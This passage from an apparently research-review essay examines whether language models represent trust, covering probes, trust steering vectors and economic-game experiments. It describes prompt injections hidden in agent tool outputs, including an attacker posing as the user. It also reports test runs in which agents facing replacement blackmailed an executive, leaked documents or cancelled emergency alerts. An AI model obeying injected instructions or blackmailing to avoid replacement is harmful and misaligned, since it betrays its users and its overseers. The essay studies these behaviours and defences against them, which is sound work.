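In *Do You Trust Me?*, Yeo, Churina and Jaidka (2026) tested newer but still small models: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Mistral 7B. They used 1,400 first-person accounts of buying and using products. The trust labels came from human readers, who rated how trustworthy each stranger's account seemed on a five-point scale. The researchers counted a rating of 3 or more as high.

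Yeo and colleagues told each model in the prompt that it was an evaluator trained to assess trustworthiness and asked it to answer "high" or "low". They recorded activations at the last token, just before the answer. They conclude that the models learned to represent trust cues during pretraining, without explicit supervision. But because the prompt asked for a judgment of trustworthiness, the results do not show that a model represents these cues when it reads a review for some other purpose.

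The researchers studied attention heads, the components in each layer that gather information from earlier tokens. They first compared the size of each head's activations for high-trust and low-trust reviews. The clearest differences appeared in the last layers in Qwen, in the middle and late layers in Mistral, and throughout Llama. They then trained a linear probe on each head using 80 percent of the reviews and tested it on the rest. The table shows each model's best linear probe result, its best result with a more flexible nonlinear probe, and the model's own accuracy at classifying reviews before and after fine-tuning on the trust labels.

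| Model | Best linear probe | Best nonlinear probe | Model before fine-tuning | Model after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.5% (layer 24) | 64.8% (layer 16) | 56.8% | 66.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 61.8% (layer 25) | 65.5% (layer 2) | 56.1% | 63.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 66.9% (layer 32) | 67.6% (layer 10) | 64.8% | 66.2% |

These accuracies are modest, and picking the best head exaggerates them. Llama has 1,024 heads, and the test set contains about 280 reviews. If high and low ratings were equally common, a head with no information about trust would be right half the time, give or take about 3 percentage points, and the best of 1,024 such heads would be right about 60 percent of the time. The best probes for Llama and Mistral clearly exceed that figure, but Qwen's best linear probe barely does. It is also unclear where the signal is, because linear and nonlinear probes work best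 at completely different layers. Probes on the combined output of each layer were more consistent, with accuracy peaking between layers 18 and 24 in all three models.

Fine-tuning adjusted a small set of added weights and left the original ones frozen. It raised the probes' accuracy slightly at some layers but did not change which layers were most accurate. Yeo and colleagues infer that fine-tuning sharpened distinctions the models already made. Consistent with this, Llama's answers were right 56.8 percent of the time before fine-tuning, while a probe on its best single head reached 66.5 percent. Selecting the best head can inflate the probe's accuracy, but Llama may still have computed information about readers' trust that it did not use in its answers.

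Probes trained on the same activations could also predict what reviewers had reported about their experience. They worked well for fairness, certainty and the reviewer's own responsibility, and less well for difficulty and disgust. Yeo and colleagues note that the first group includes the judgments psychologists link most closely to trust. However, they trained a separate probe for each quality, so the results do not show that the models use fairness or certainty to judge trustworthiness. They also compared the probes by F1 score, which can be high simply because a label is common. If 80 percent of reviewers reported fair treatment, a probe that always predicted "fair" would have an F1 score of 0.89.

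The models only classified reviews. They did not use the reviews to buy products or recommend them to users, so we do not know whether the probes would predict a model's reliance on a review.

### Sources and other agents

When software agents work together, the trustee may be another agent. He, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *To trust or not to trust*, assembled more than 20,000 messages between agents. Each message either met six standards, including factual accuracy, relevance and clarity, or broke exactly one of them. They measured attention weights, which determine how much a model draws on each earlier token, rather than activations. A simple classifier that used each head's average attention to the message separated good messages from bad ones more clearly than GPT-4o's ratings did.

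He et al. describe this as a mismatch between a model's internal attention and its final output. The comparison is less direct than that, because the attention patterns they present come from Llama 3.1 8B, the ratings come from a different model, and the classifier was trained on thousands of labelled examples. The classifier also measures the quality of a message, which may not match whether an agent believes it. The researchers used the scores in a separate system to filter out suspect messages, which doesn't test whether the scores predict what an agent would have believed.

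A source's expertise can also be read from a model's activations. In *Who Endorsed It?*, Mammen, Joswin and Venkitachalam (2026) had correct answers to exam questions rewritten in styles ranging from a high-school student's to a professor's. Subtracting the average activations for the student's style from those for the professor's gave a direction for expertise, although no text named its author. In a separate test, they measured how far 11 models deferred to experts by adding a line to a question saying that someone, such as a physician, thought a particular option was correct. An 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 lost 2 percentage points of accuracy on medical questions when a first-year medical student endorsed a wrong answer, and 36 points when a board-certified physician did. Steering away from the expertise direction reduced this deference, which suggests some connection between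 how expert a text sounds and how far a model relies on an expert.

Pradhan and Goley (2026), in *Trust, but Don't Verify*, came closer to the question of whether a model's reading of a source matches its reliance on that source. They gave models a workplace chat in which four people estimated the same quantity, and asked for a single estimate. If the analyst's figure is *a*, the average of the others is *c* and the model's estimate is *y*, then the model's reliance on the analyst is

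(*y* − *c*) / (*a* − *c*).

Suppose the others think that a company keeps about 82 percent of its customers and the analyst says 49 percent. A model that answers 55 percent has moved 27 of the 33 points toward the analyst's figure, which is a reliance of 0.82.

In some versions of the chat, the analyst described a sensible method but reported impossible statistics, such as a 95 percent confidence interval only 0.06 percentage points wide from a sample of 2,400. When nobody else in the chat agreed with the analyst, Claude Opus 4.5's average reliance was 0.67 with impossible statistics and 0.68 with valid ones. For GPT-5.4, the figures were 0.48 and 0.58. Yet when the researchers showed models only the claim about customers and asked for a statistical review, all six identified the flaw at least 95 percent of the time. On a marketing example, no model did so more than 23 percent of the time,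 so part of the failure comes from being unable to spot the flaw.

Pradhan and Goley then trained probes on two open models, Qwen 32B and OLMo 3.1 32B Think. They measured success by AUC, the probability that a probe scores a random example of one kind above a random example of the other, so 0.5 is chance. A probe for whether the analyst's method suited the task, trained on one subject and tested on another, reached 0.83 in Qwen and 0.92 in OLMo. A similar probe for whether the statistics were possible reached only 0.52 and 0.56.

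The second probe worked better when the model's input was the claim alone, with average scores of 0.87 and 0.88. In those averages, a probe that gets everything backwards counts as successful. For example, the probe trained on the public health claim ranked every pair of claims about customers the wrong way round, with an AUC of 0.00, which the researchers scored as 1.00. The activations differed between possible and impossible statistics, but no single direction in them separated the two across subjects.

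Of all the studies here, this one shows the closest match between what a probe reads and what the models choose. The models relied on the analyst when the method sounded appropriate, and the first probe could read whether it did. To check that the models used this information, Pradhan and Goley corrupted the words presenting the analyst's claim and then restored the original activations one layer at a time. Restoring the early layers at those words recovered much of the original estimate. The words clearly affect the estimate, but the probe's own direction may not drive it, because restoring a whole layer brings back far more than the component a probe reads.

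The result also makes it harder to choose labels for a probe. A probe trained to separate sound from unsound evidence might poorly predict which sources a model would believe, because the models hardly distinguished the two. A probe for convincing style might predict this better, even though style is a bad reason to trust a source.

### Information that a model does not use

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, notes that an accurate probe may detect a feature that only correlates with the one it is meant to measure, or information that later layers never use.

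*Decodability Is Not Validity* (Klein, 2026) shows how large the first problem can be. Klein trained probes to read opinions of the service in restaurant reviews, using a training set in which opinions of the food and the service matched 90 percent of the time. He then tested the probes on reviews edited to change only the opinion of the food. In Qwen2.5-7B, this edit moved the "service" score by 54 to 83 percent of the gap between the scores for good and bad service, depending on the probe, even though the probes were about equally accurate.

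A probe for good service can be perfectly accurate even when its score also depends on the food. Suppose the score is *T* + 0.5*N*, where *T* is 1 for good service and 0 for bad, and *N* is 1 for good food and 0 for bad. Every review with good service then scores at least 1 and every review with bad service scores at most 0.5, so the probe ranks the reviews perfectly by service.

Stories about trust create the same risk, since a trusted colleague in a story is usually also competent, pleasant and successful. One of the probes Klein tested was the difference between averages, the method Debnath and colleagues used. The effect became much smaller when he trained on reviews in which opinions of food and service were unrelated. This suggests writing stories in which some trusted colleagues are unpleasant and some distrusted ones are charming.

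Kumar and Chopra's work on Gemma-4, an open model from Google, is an example of the second problem. They gave the model wrong answers with endorsements of increasing strength. The model accepted about 13 percent of the wrong answers when the endorsement was hesitant and 67 percent when the endorsement cited an authoritative source. The average reading along the endorsement direction also rose with the strength of the endorsement. But removing that direction from the activations only reduced acceptance of wrong answers from 58.7 to 55.8 percent, so the direction had almost no influence on whether the model accepted them.

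The evidence that trust can be read from activations is also weaker than this suggests. The rising order is based on averages for a few kinds of wording, and a classifier trained on Gemma-4's activations was barely better than chance at telling prompts with a wrong endorsement from prompts with none. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) reports a similar gap on a subject unrelated to trust. In Qwen3 14B, probes could often recover a concept's broader category, but changing the directions they used had only a weak effect on the words the model predicted.

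A further difficulty is that trust should change as a partner builds up a record, but all the trust probes described here read single texts or single exchanges. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) warns that a direction's meaning can change as the conversation's context grows. A probe that reads trust correctly in a one-line story might measure something else after ten rounds with the same partner, and a falling score could reflect either lost trust or a change in how the model represents it.

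## Does changing a trust direction change what an assistant relies on?

Adding a learned vector to a language model's activations can make the model rely more, or less, on claims it cannot check. Lasnier and colleagues showed this in October 2026 with six open models from the Qwen 3.5, Llama 3.1 and OLMo 3 families. Their experiment is the most direct test of a model's own trust in someone. The same vectors also changed how often AI agents obeyed malicious instructions hidden in what they read. It is much less certain that the vectors act on anything the models normally use to judge people.

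### Two helpful replies to one request

Lasnier and colleagues built 2,000 conversations. Each ends with a user's message containing an unverifiable claim, followed by two helpful replies, only one of which relies on that claim. In one example, a user asks how tightly to fasten the intake manifold bolts on a 2018 Camry, and the assistant gives the standard figure of 13 newton metres. The user objects that the manufacturer has emailed an update raising it to 18. In the trusting reply, the assistant tells the user to use 18. In the distrusting reply, it recommends 18 if the updated sheet confirms it, and 13 otherwise.

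The scenarios cover Mayer's three factors, with 30 one-line sketches for each. In one ability scenario, a user reports having isolated an electrical circuit and asks for the next step. In a benevolence scenario, a user wants help complaining about a neighbour whose side the assistant has not heard. In an integrity scenario, a user who has already misremembered one figure offers another from memory.

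Claude Opus 5 expanded the sketches into conversations and then screened them. Both replies had to answer the request, and neither could openly state whether the assistant trusted the user. Trusting replies average 165 words and distrusting ones 174, so length does little to distinguish them. The researchers checked 60 pairs by hand and agreed with the label for which reply was trusting in 53 of them.

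The difference between the replies could still reflect caution rather than distrust. In the published examples, the distrusting assistant adds a condition, suggests a safer command or leaves an unconfirmed claim out of a reference letter. An assistant that believed the user but habitually double-checked everything might write the same replies.

### Learning the vectors

The simplest way to find a direction is to subtract one set of average activations from another. This would not have worked on the user's message, because these models process text from left to right. The activations on that message are the same whichever reply follows, so the difference between the averages would be zero.

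Lasnier and colleagues instead used bi-directional preference optimization, which searches for a vector that changes the probabilities of whole replies. Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) developed the method in *Personalized Steering of Large Language Models* after finding that averaged vectors sometimes failed. In one test, they used an averaged vector to steer Llama 2 toward seeking wealth and gave it the answer that it should secretly keep some buried gold, but the model went on to recommend honesty.

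Call the trusting reply *T* and the distrusting reply *D*. Let *p*₀ be the probability that the unmodified model gives to a reply, and *p*ᵥ the probability it gives when the researchers add the vector *v*. For each pair of replies, the method calculates a loss:

loss = −log σ( β [ log(*p*ᵥ(*T*) / *p*₀(*T*)) − log(*p*ᵥ(*D*) / *p*₀(*D*)) ] )

Here σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + *e*^(−*x*)), which maps any number to one between 0 and 1, and β is a constant that Lasnier and colleagues set to 0.5. A vector of zeros changes neither probability, so the expression in square brackets is 0 and the loss is 0.69. A vector that doubles the probability of *T* and halves the probability of *D* makes the bracketed expression log 4, about 1.39, and the loss falls to 0.41.

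Training adjusts *v* to lower the loss and keeps the model's weights fixed. In about half of the batches, chosen at random, the procedure subtracts *v* instead of adding it and rewards the distrusting reply. This bi-directional training makes −*v* favour distrust, so the same vector can increase or decrease trust.

The loss depends only on the relative probabilities of the two replies. A vector that halved the probability of *T* and cut that of *D* to an eighth would also give a loss of 0.41, even though both replies would be less likely. Lasnier and colleagues saw both probabilities fall in early runs, so for most of their vectors they added a second term that rewards a high probability for the trusting reply.

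Cao and colleagues steered a single layer, whereas Lasnier and colleagues learned a vector for every layer at once. Steering all layers had a stronger effect. In one set of agent tests with Qwen3.5-9B, a single vector at layer 13 reduced harmful actions from 21.0 to 14.7 percent, while the full set of vectors reduced them to 1.7 percent.

The effect does not need every layer equally, however. The researchers tried penalising vectors that spread their length widely, using the measure

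(sum of the lengths)² / (sum of the squared lengths).

This measure equals 1 if only one layer has a nonzero vector, and equals the number of layers if all the vectors have the same length. For vectors on the user's message, a mild penalty lowered the measure from 28.5 to 12.2 with little loss of effect. The remaining vector length was mostly in the middle and final layers. A penalty five times as large weakened the steering considerably.

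*Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (2025) is more pessimistic about the method. It suggests that comparing the steered model with the original discourages large changes, and cites reports of weaker results on production-sized models. Lasnier and colleagues still found large effects in Llama 3.1 70B, the largest model they tested.

### Steering the user's message or the reply

Lasnier and colleagues trained two sets of vectors for each model. They added one set to the words of the user's last message and the other to the words of the reply as the model produced them.

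Vectors applied to the reply can change it directly, for example by making the model more likely to write "please double-check", without changing how the model took in the user's message. Vectors applied to the user's message have to work through information that the model later draws on. Lasnier and colleagues therefore argue that success with these vectors would be evidence that steering alters the model's representation of how trustworthy the user is. This goes too far, because the training still scored the vectors only by their effect on replies. The model could be drawing on a lower estimate of the user's trustworthiness or on a general signal to be careful.

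To test the vectors, the researchers generated replies with and without steering to 200 conversations they had kept out of training. Another model, GPT-OSS-120B, chose the more trusting reply in each pair. It judged every pair in both orders, to control for any effect of order. If steering did nothing, the steered reply would be chosen about half the time. In all six models, and with both sets of vectors, GPT-OSS-120B chose the steered reply more often when the researchers added the vectors and less often when they subtracted them.

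The judge agreed with human judgment in 47 of 60 comparisons (78.3 percent). Random mistakes would make the effect look smaller. For example, if the steered reply were truly more trusting 90 percent of the time, the judge would pick it about 73 percent of the time. Systematic mistakes would be more serious. If the judge treated any caveat as a sign of distrust, the win rates would partly measure how many caveats the model wrote.

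### Agents that read hostile text

The agent tests depend less on the judge's opinion of tone, because they mostly measure what a model does with its tools. AgentDojo gives an agent an ordinary task, such as adding up a month's spending, and hides an attacker's instruction in a tool output. A tool output is the text an agent gets back when it opens a web page or looks up a bank account. The hidden instruction, called a prompt injection, might tell the agent to send money to a stranger.

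Lasnier and colleagues added the user-message vectors to every user message and every tool output. They multiplied the vectors by a strength between −2 and +2, where negative values lower trust. Training had used only −1 and +1. The table shows the percentage of 944 attacks that succeeded, and each model's score out of 100 on a separate set of harmless agent tasks.

| Model | Attacks succeeding at −2 | Unsteered | At +1 | At +2 | Harmless tasks at −2 | Unsteered |
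|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 1.1% | 14.3% | 16.2% | 9.3% | 54.0 | 68.6 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 7.1% | 33.6% | 42.0% | 37.4% | 70.3 | 74.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.3% | 2.2% | 2.2% | 1.4% | 46.3 | 48.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1.6% | 6.0% | 6.0% | 5.1% | 35.0 | 44.8 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 0.1% | 0.9% | 2.6% | 3.2% | 7.2 | 30.3 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 2.2% | 11.4% | 16.6% | 17.8% | 23.9 | 41.7 |

The result was clearest for Qwen3.5-27B. Lowering trust prevented almost four fifths of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, while the model's score on harmless tasks fell by only 6 percent. OLMo-3-7B lost about three quarters of its score on harmless tasks, and there were few successful attacks to prevent, since fewer than 1 percent succeeded without steering.

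At the milder strength of −1, Qwen3.5-27B's score on harmless tasks fell less, by under one point, and attacks on it succeeded 20.8 percent of the time. Every model's average score across four tests of knowledge, reasoning and tool use stayed within 2.7 points of its unsteered level at strengths of −1 and +1. A general loss of ability therefore does not explain most of the protection at −1.

In AgentHarm, the user asks for something harmful. Raising trust made most models more compliant with these requests. Lowering trust reduced the harmful score in all six models. This score measures how much of the harmful task the agent carried out, so it could also fall because a model does less of every task. The drop therefore needs to be compared with the drop on the matching harmless tasks.

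In OLMo-3-7B, the harmful score fell by 80 percent, from 8.4 to 1.7, and the score on harmless tasks fell by 76 percent. The model did not refuse harmful requests more often, so it seems to have done less on both kinds of task. The effect was more selective in Llama 3.1 70B, whose harmful score fell by more than half, from 25.5 to 11.2, while its score on harmless tasks fell by about a fifth.

Llama 3.1 70B also refused more harmful requests (70 percent, up from 45) and more harmless ones (13 percent, up from under 1). None of the training replies contained a refusal, so the vectors changed behaviour beyond what they were trained on.

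These results come from models answering without a separate reasoning stage. The researchers repeated AgentHarm on Qwen3.5-9B with reasoning turned on. Steering still changed the model's behaviour, but steering at −2 lowered its score on harmless tasks by 5.0 points, compared with 14.6 without reasoning. The vectors may therefore have different side effects in models that reason before they act, as most leading models now do.

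### Distrusting a person or a piece of text

Lasnier and colleagues protected the agents in AgentDojo by adding the vectors to the tool outputs, which contained the attacks. When they lowered trust only in the user's messages, attacks succeeded at least as often as without steering. In Qwen3.5-9B, the success rate rose from 14.3 to 21.2 percent at −2. The researchers suggest that a model that trusts its user less may rely more on what its tools return.

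This result counts against the simple explanation that the vectors make an agent cautious about everything, because a generally cautious agent should have been warier of the injected instructions too. The vectors also didn't just stop the models from reading tool outputs properly, since the models did about equally well on harmless tasks with or without steering on those outputs.

The result is also some evidence against the idea that the vectors lower the model's opinion of a person. In the AgentDojo examples that Lasnier and colleagues print, the attacker poses as the user with lines like "Important message from me, Emma Johnson". If steering the user's message had lowered the model's opinion of Emma Johnson, the model should have been less willing to obey another message in her name. Instead, the effect was limited to the text that was steered. The vectors may act more by marking a particular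 passage as one to discount than by changing how the model judges whoever wrote it.

Kumar and Chopra found separate source and user directions, and their results also suggest that changing a trust direction changes what a model relies on. In three open models, removing the source direction reduced acceptance of a source's wrong answers by 64 to 78 percentage points, while removing the user direction reduced it by at most 11 points. When the endorsement of a wrong answer appeared in a retrieved document, removing the source direction reduced acceptance by about 20 to 31 points. Training a model to be sceptical of its users may therefore do little to protect it from a misleading web page.

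The two studies differ on what makes the effect specific to a source. Kumar and Chopra needed different directions for sources and users, whereas Lasnier and colleagues used the same vectors for both, and the effect depended on where they added them. The same vectors might work for both because they rely on something common to the two cases. Kumar and Chopra suggest that their source and user directions share a large component that marks any endorsement, although they did not isolate it.

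In a third set of tests, Agentic Misalignment, an agent reads company emails revealing that it will soon be replaced or restricted, and the researchers record whether it blackmails an executive, leaks documents or cancels an emergency alert. Raising trust increased leaking in most models, but it did not generally increase blackmail or cancelled alerts. Lasnier and colleagues note that someone asks the agent for the documents but nobody asks it to do the other two things, and they conclude that the vectors mainly affect whether a model acts on what others ask.

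The results for lower trust fit that conclusion less well. Without being asked, Qwen3.5-27B blackmailed the executive in 73 percent of unsteered runs and 3 percent of runs at −2. At −2, it may have been less sure that the emails were true, since the researchers applied the steering to all the text it read. Greater caution about drastic actions would also explain the drop.

### What the angles between vectors show

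The vectors for the user's message and those for the reply are almost at right angles, with cosine similarities from −0.06 to 0.17 across the six models. Lasnier and colleagues conclude that the representation of trust differs between the two places. Chance differences between training runs probably don't explain the low similarity. When the researchers translated the conversations into Chinese, Spanish and French and trained new vectors for the user's message in Qwen3.5-9B, the similarities between languages were higher, at 0.56 to 0.64.

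But two vectors can point in different directions and still do the same thing. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, explain why. For small changes, adding a vector *v* at one layer changes the model's output by approximately *Jv*, where *J* is a table of numbers describing how the output responds to each activation. If some other vector *w* has no effect on the output, then *Jw* = 0 and

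*J*(*v* + *w*) = *Jv* + *Jw* = *Jv*.

Adding *w* to *v* can change *v*'s direction a lot without changing its effect on behaviour. Many different vectors therefore produce the same behaviour, so we cannot tell from behaviour alone which of them, if any, the model uses.

Venkatesh and Kurapath also compared vectors from two extraction methods in two small models. The vectors' cosine similarities ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, yet texts steered with them scored about the same for qualities such as politeness. The experiment is weaker than the argument, because two vectors that barely affected those qualities would also have produced similar scores.

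The same caution applies to comparing the trust vectors with the directions for refusal and sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user. In three smaller models, Lasnier and colleagues found average similarities below 0.02 in size, with no layer exceeding 0.11. The trust vectors are therefore distinct from these directions, but they could still have similar effects.

The researchers therefore also steered with the sycophancy and refusal directions. Sycophancy steering changed most scores by less than 5 points. Refusal steering damaged the models. In Qwen3.5-9B, it lowered the score on harmless tasks from 68.6 to 27.4 at one extreme and to 4.8 at the other. Neither direction reproduced the pattern from the trust vectors, which cut successful attacks on the same model from 14.3 to 1.1 percent.

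The comparison was uneven, though. The trust vectors were optimised for their effect on replies and applied at every layer to everything the agent read. The refusal and sycophancy directions were computed from averages and applied at a single layer while the model wrote. A sycophancy vector trained and applied the same way as the trust vectors might have had a larger effect. The study also did not compare the trust vectors with a direction for caution or hedging, which is the most likely alternative given how the distrusting replies are written.

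### When more trust means fewer successful attacks

In four of the six models, attacks succeeded less often at +2 than at +1. This suggests that the vectors don't simply control how far an agent relies on what it reads, since attacks should then succeed more often with every increase in strength. In Qwen3.5-9B, 9.3 percent of attacks succeeded at +2, compared with 14.3 percent with no steering. Blackmail by Qwen3.5-27B followed a similar pattern, rising from 73 to 83 percent of runs at +1 and then falling to 47 percent at +2.

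This could be because +2 is twice the strength used in training, so training did not ensure that the vectors would still work as intended. At +2, Qwen3.5-9B lost a third of its score on a hard reasoning test, and a confused agent may fail to carry out an attacker's instructions. Yet the model did as well as before on harmless agent tasks. The model may instead have given more weight to the user's original request, since the researchers raised trust in that too. Whatever the reason, the strength setting is not a reliable scale of trust beyond the range used in training.

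### Creating a behaviour or revealing its cause

Lasnier and colleagues have shown that changing a model's activations on a user's message changes whether the model relies on the user's claims. This causal effect appeared in every model they tested. We would need further evidence to conclude that the models normally use the trained direction to decide whom to rely on, because training rewarded any vector that produced the right replies.

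Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, showed that common intervention methods push activations outside the range that ordinary text produces. This can be harmless if later layers ignore the difference. But it can also activate pathways that the model never uses on ordinary text, and an intervention can produce the right answer through those pathways.

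In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) tested how readily optimisation finds such pathways. They planted artificial pathways in four language models and made sure that none of their ordinary test sentences activated them. They then trained an intervention to change whether the model chose "he" or "she". When the planted pathways produced clearly unusual activity, 81 to 100 percent of successful interventions worked mainly through them.

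Models without planted pathways may have few of these shortcuts. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8 percent of successes depended on unusual activity in individual units. In Qwen2.5-7B, the figure was about 30 percent for one kind of intervention on a grammar task, but Liu and Chen had deliberately kept that intervention away from the directions the model mainly uses. They used a different training method from Lasnier and colleagues, so the percentages don't apply to trust vectors, but the risk still does because both methods reward success regardless of how it comes about.

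The size of a vector can also indicate whether it recreates a natural state. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (Shih, Winnicki and Darve, 2026) studied vectors that made models perform simple language tasks, such as translating words from English to Spanish. The effective vectors were 26 times as large as the natural change in activations in Llama and 77 times as large in Qwen. When the researchers shrank the vectors to natural size, the effect almost disappeared. These vectors acted on one layer, and vectors spread over many layers may not need to be so large. Lasnier and colleagues do not compare the size of their vectors with the natural difference between a user whom the model believes and one whom it doubts.

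Shih and colleagues also describe better evidence. They trained models to track a changing state, then edited the activations that stored it. The models applied the next step to the edited value, and when the researchers changed that step, the answer changed to match. The edit had therefore changed something the models then used according to the task's rules.

A similar test for trust could use claims that call for more caution. In the published examples, believing the user means taking fewer precautions. Suppose a user says they have *not* backed up a disk. A model with a lower estimate of the user's reliability should give this claim less weight too, while a model that had only become more cautious would readily accept it.

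Lasnier and colleagues also did not use their vectors as probes. Each of their training pairs has two replies to the same message, so the pairs never contrast a reliable user with an unreliable one. We therefore don't know whether an unsteered model's activations vary along these vectors when users seem more or less trustworthy, or whether that variation predicts which claims the model will accept. The vectors can control reliance, but they may or may not also measure trust.

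The models in this study did not play an economic game either. They sent no money and did not estimate what a partner would return, so their replies cannot be compared with a break-even point. In a trust game, lowering trust should reduce what a model sends to a partner who might keep the money, but not gifts that nobody could repay. A vector that made the model more cautious in general might reduce both.

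## Do steering directions change choices in games?

Steering can change what a language model chooses in an economic game, in some experiments by 40 percent of the money at stake. But researchers have mostly steered directions for altruism, forgiveness or cooperation in these games, and Lasnier and colleagues tested their trust vectors outside games. No study seems to have measured whether steering with a trust direction learned elsewhere changes how much money a model sends or whether it delegates a task. In the nearest attempt, steering a feature that responds to mentions of trust barely changed a model's choices. Work on related directions shows how a vector can raise the amount a model sends without increasing its trust.

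### Altruism vectors and the amount sent

Sun and Zhang (2026), in *Persona Vectors in Games*, built an altruism vector for Qwen 2.5-7B, a small open model. The model answered each of 50 moral dilemmas under two instructions, one to put others first and one to put itself first. GPT-4.1-mini rated how altruistic each answer was, and the researchers kept the pairs where the answers clearly differed. The vector is the average difference in activations between the two kinds of answer. While the model played a game, the researchers added this vector, scaled by a factor β, at layer 20.

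In the dictator game, one player receives $100 and decides how much to give to a partner who has no say. The model gave $15 on average without steering and $55 at β = 3. Subtracting the vector had weaker effects. Below β = −2, the model even offered more, both in the dictator game and in the ultimatum game, where the partner can reject an offer, leaving both players with nothing. Sun and Zhang suggest that altruism and selfishness may lie along different directions. Strong steering may also have disrupted the model, since its answers became less coherent and occasionally switched between English and Chinese.

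An altruism vector can also change how much a model sends in the trust game. In *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to rewrite activations as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at once. These features are often easier to interpret than the raw activations. They told Llama 3.1 8B that it was either a "generous" or a "selfish" decision maker in the dictator game and looked for features that differed between the two prompts. The model gave 49.1 percent of its money when told it was generous, 22.1 percent when told it was selfish and 46.4 percent when told neither.

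To test whether the features affected giving, Zhang and colleagues ran the generous prompt but set selected features to the values they had under the selfish prompt. Changing 328 features that are mostly active on reasoning tasks lowered giving by 10.3 percentage points. Changing 328 other candidate features, chosen at random, lowered it by 0.6 points.

They then combined features from the dictator game into a steering vector and applied it in the trust game. The model sent 16.4 percent of its money without steering, 43.2 percent when they added the vector and 2.8 percent when they subtracted it. The vector barely changed the model's answers to three number puzzles, so it does not just raise or lower every number the model gives.

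The altruism vector was not built from information about whether a partner would repay. So if a "trust" vector raised transfers by the same amount, that alone would not show that the model had come to trust its partner. The altruism vector might also have raised the model's estimate of repayment, but Zhang and colleagues did not measure that estimate.

Without steering, Llama gave away almost half its money in the dictator game, where nothing could come back, but sent only a sixth of it in the trust game, where the partner could return some. Subtracting the first amount from the second would give a negative measure of trust. In Cox's experiments, people sent more when repayment was possible. Llama may have treated the trust game as an investment decision that called for caution rather than generosity.

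Sun and Zhang also used their vector as a probe. Instructions to be altruistic raised the model's average score along the vector, and scores were also higher in games where those instructions produced more altruistic answers. However, they averaged the score over the whole answer, including the choice and its justification, so it may reflect a decision the model had already written down.

### Sounding forgiving and sending less

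Sun and Zhang built a forgiveness vector in the same way. They tested it in eight scenarios, including trust games in which the partner had kept all the money and either had or had not apologized. As they increased the steering strength, GPT-4.1-mini rated the steered model's answers as more forgiving, but the steered model sent less money.

The model's written answers suggest why. With strong steering, it talked about "rebuilding confidence" and proposed sending a modest amount, around $30, as a sign of trust. Without steering, it was more likely to sympathise with the partner's difficulties and point to the possible gains from investing. Steering also made the model's choices less forgiving in a game where it could pay to punish a partner, and in one where it had to choose between partners with different records.

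Sending less to someone who has cheated before may be consistent with forgiving them. A person might sincerely want to repair a relationship and still start with a small sum. The vector's training examples were about second chances and restoring trust rather than amounts of money, so it may have done roughly what they implied. But a researcher who judged the vector only by the model's language would have predicted the wrong change in the amount sent.

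Altruism steering produced a milder mismatch in the apology game, where the model has caused its partner to lose $100 and decides how much to pay in compensation. Between β = 0 and β = 5, the altruism rating tripled but the offer rose by only half. These increases are hard to compare because a low rating can triple easily. The trust game gives clearer evidence of a split between rhetoric and strategy, because the rating and the money moved in opposite directions.

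### Expecting generosity from others

Sun and Zhang also built vectors for what the model expects of other people. These come closest to trust, because trust rests on an expectation of how the other party will act. Altruism and forgiveness don't require expecting good behavior, since a donor can give to someone who will certainly keep everything, and a forgiving person may expect to be cheated again. Someone who expects a partner to be generous has a reason to rely on that partner, but this expectation is still closer to an estimate of the partner's benevolence than to trust itself.

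Sun and Zhang built the expectation vectors by contrasting instructions to be optimistic about other people's altruism or forgiveness with instructions to be pessimistic. They then reversed the roles in their games, so that the model predicted how much the other player would give it instead of deciding how much to give. The expectation vectors changed these predictions more, and more consistently in the intended direction, than the vectors for the model's own altruism and forgiveness did. Sun and Zhang conclude that the model represents "I am altruistic" and "other agents are altruistic" at least partly separately.

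The comparison supports that conclusion only weakly. The vectors are plain differences between averages and may have different lengths, so the same β may steer the model more strongly with one vector than with another. The expectation vectors also came from text in which the model predicted other people's behaviour, which was also its task in the test. A general shift towards optimistic language could explain some of the effect.

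The larger gap is that Sun and Zhang tested the expectation vectors only on predictions, not on how much money the model sent. Suppose steering raised the share that a model expected back from 25 to 40 percent of the tripled money. Each dollar sent would then go from an expected loss of 25 cents to an expected gain of 20 cents. A model that maximized its expected payoff would go from sending nothing to sending everything, but would still give nothing in the dictator game. Without measuring the amount sent, we don't know whether steering a model's expectations would also change its choices.

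### Directions that differ without controlling choices

Kumar and colleagues found that a direction can distinguish trusting models from distrustful ones and still have little influence on what they send. They trained prosocial and antisocial models on documents describing AI users as helpful or exploitative. They then computed the direction separating the two models' activations and compared it with existing vectors for character types. The prosocial end matched vectors for caregivers, optimists and altruists, while the antisocial end matched those for saboteurs, spies and hackers.

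Steering along a combination of the character vectors changed transfers in the trust game by at most 9 cents out of $10. Steering along a direction for negative emotions changed them by at most 13 cents, even with pushes up to four times the natural difference between the prosocial and antisocial models. Stronger pushes had larger effects. The two models' transfers differed by several dollars in some conditions, so these directions cannot explain much of the difference.

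*Computational Basis of LLM's Decision Making in Social Simulation* (Ma, 2025; published in *Sociological Methodology* in 2026) reports larger effects from steering Llama 3.1 8B in a dictator game, although random variation could account for much of the main result. Ma gave the model a gender and an age, told it whether it would later meet the recipient, and described the game as one of giving or taking. Ma then computed a vector for each variable from the difference between average activations, such as those for male and female characters.

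Ma injected a gender vector at 1,891 combinations of layer and strength (31 layers and 61 strengths) and ran 1,000 trials of each. For every combination, a regression estimated how much being female raised the model's chance of giving something. The estimate was statistically significant in 320 combinations, or 17 percent, and positive in 315 of those. It was usually positive even when the injection should have weakened the effect of being female, and it had almost no correlation with the injection's strength.

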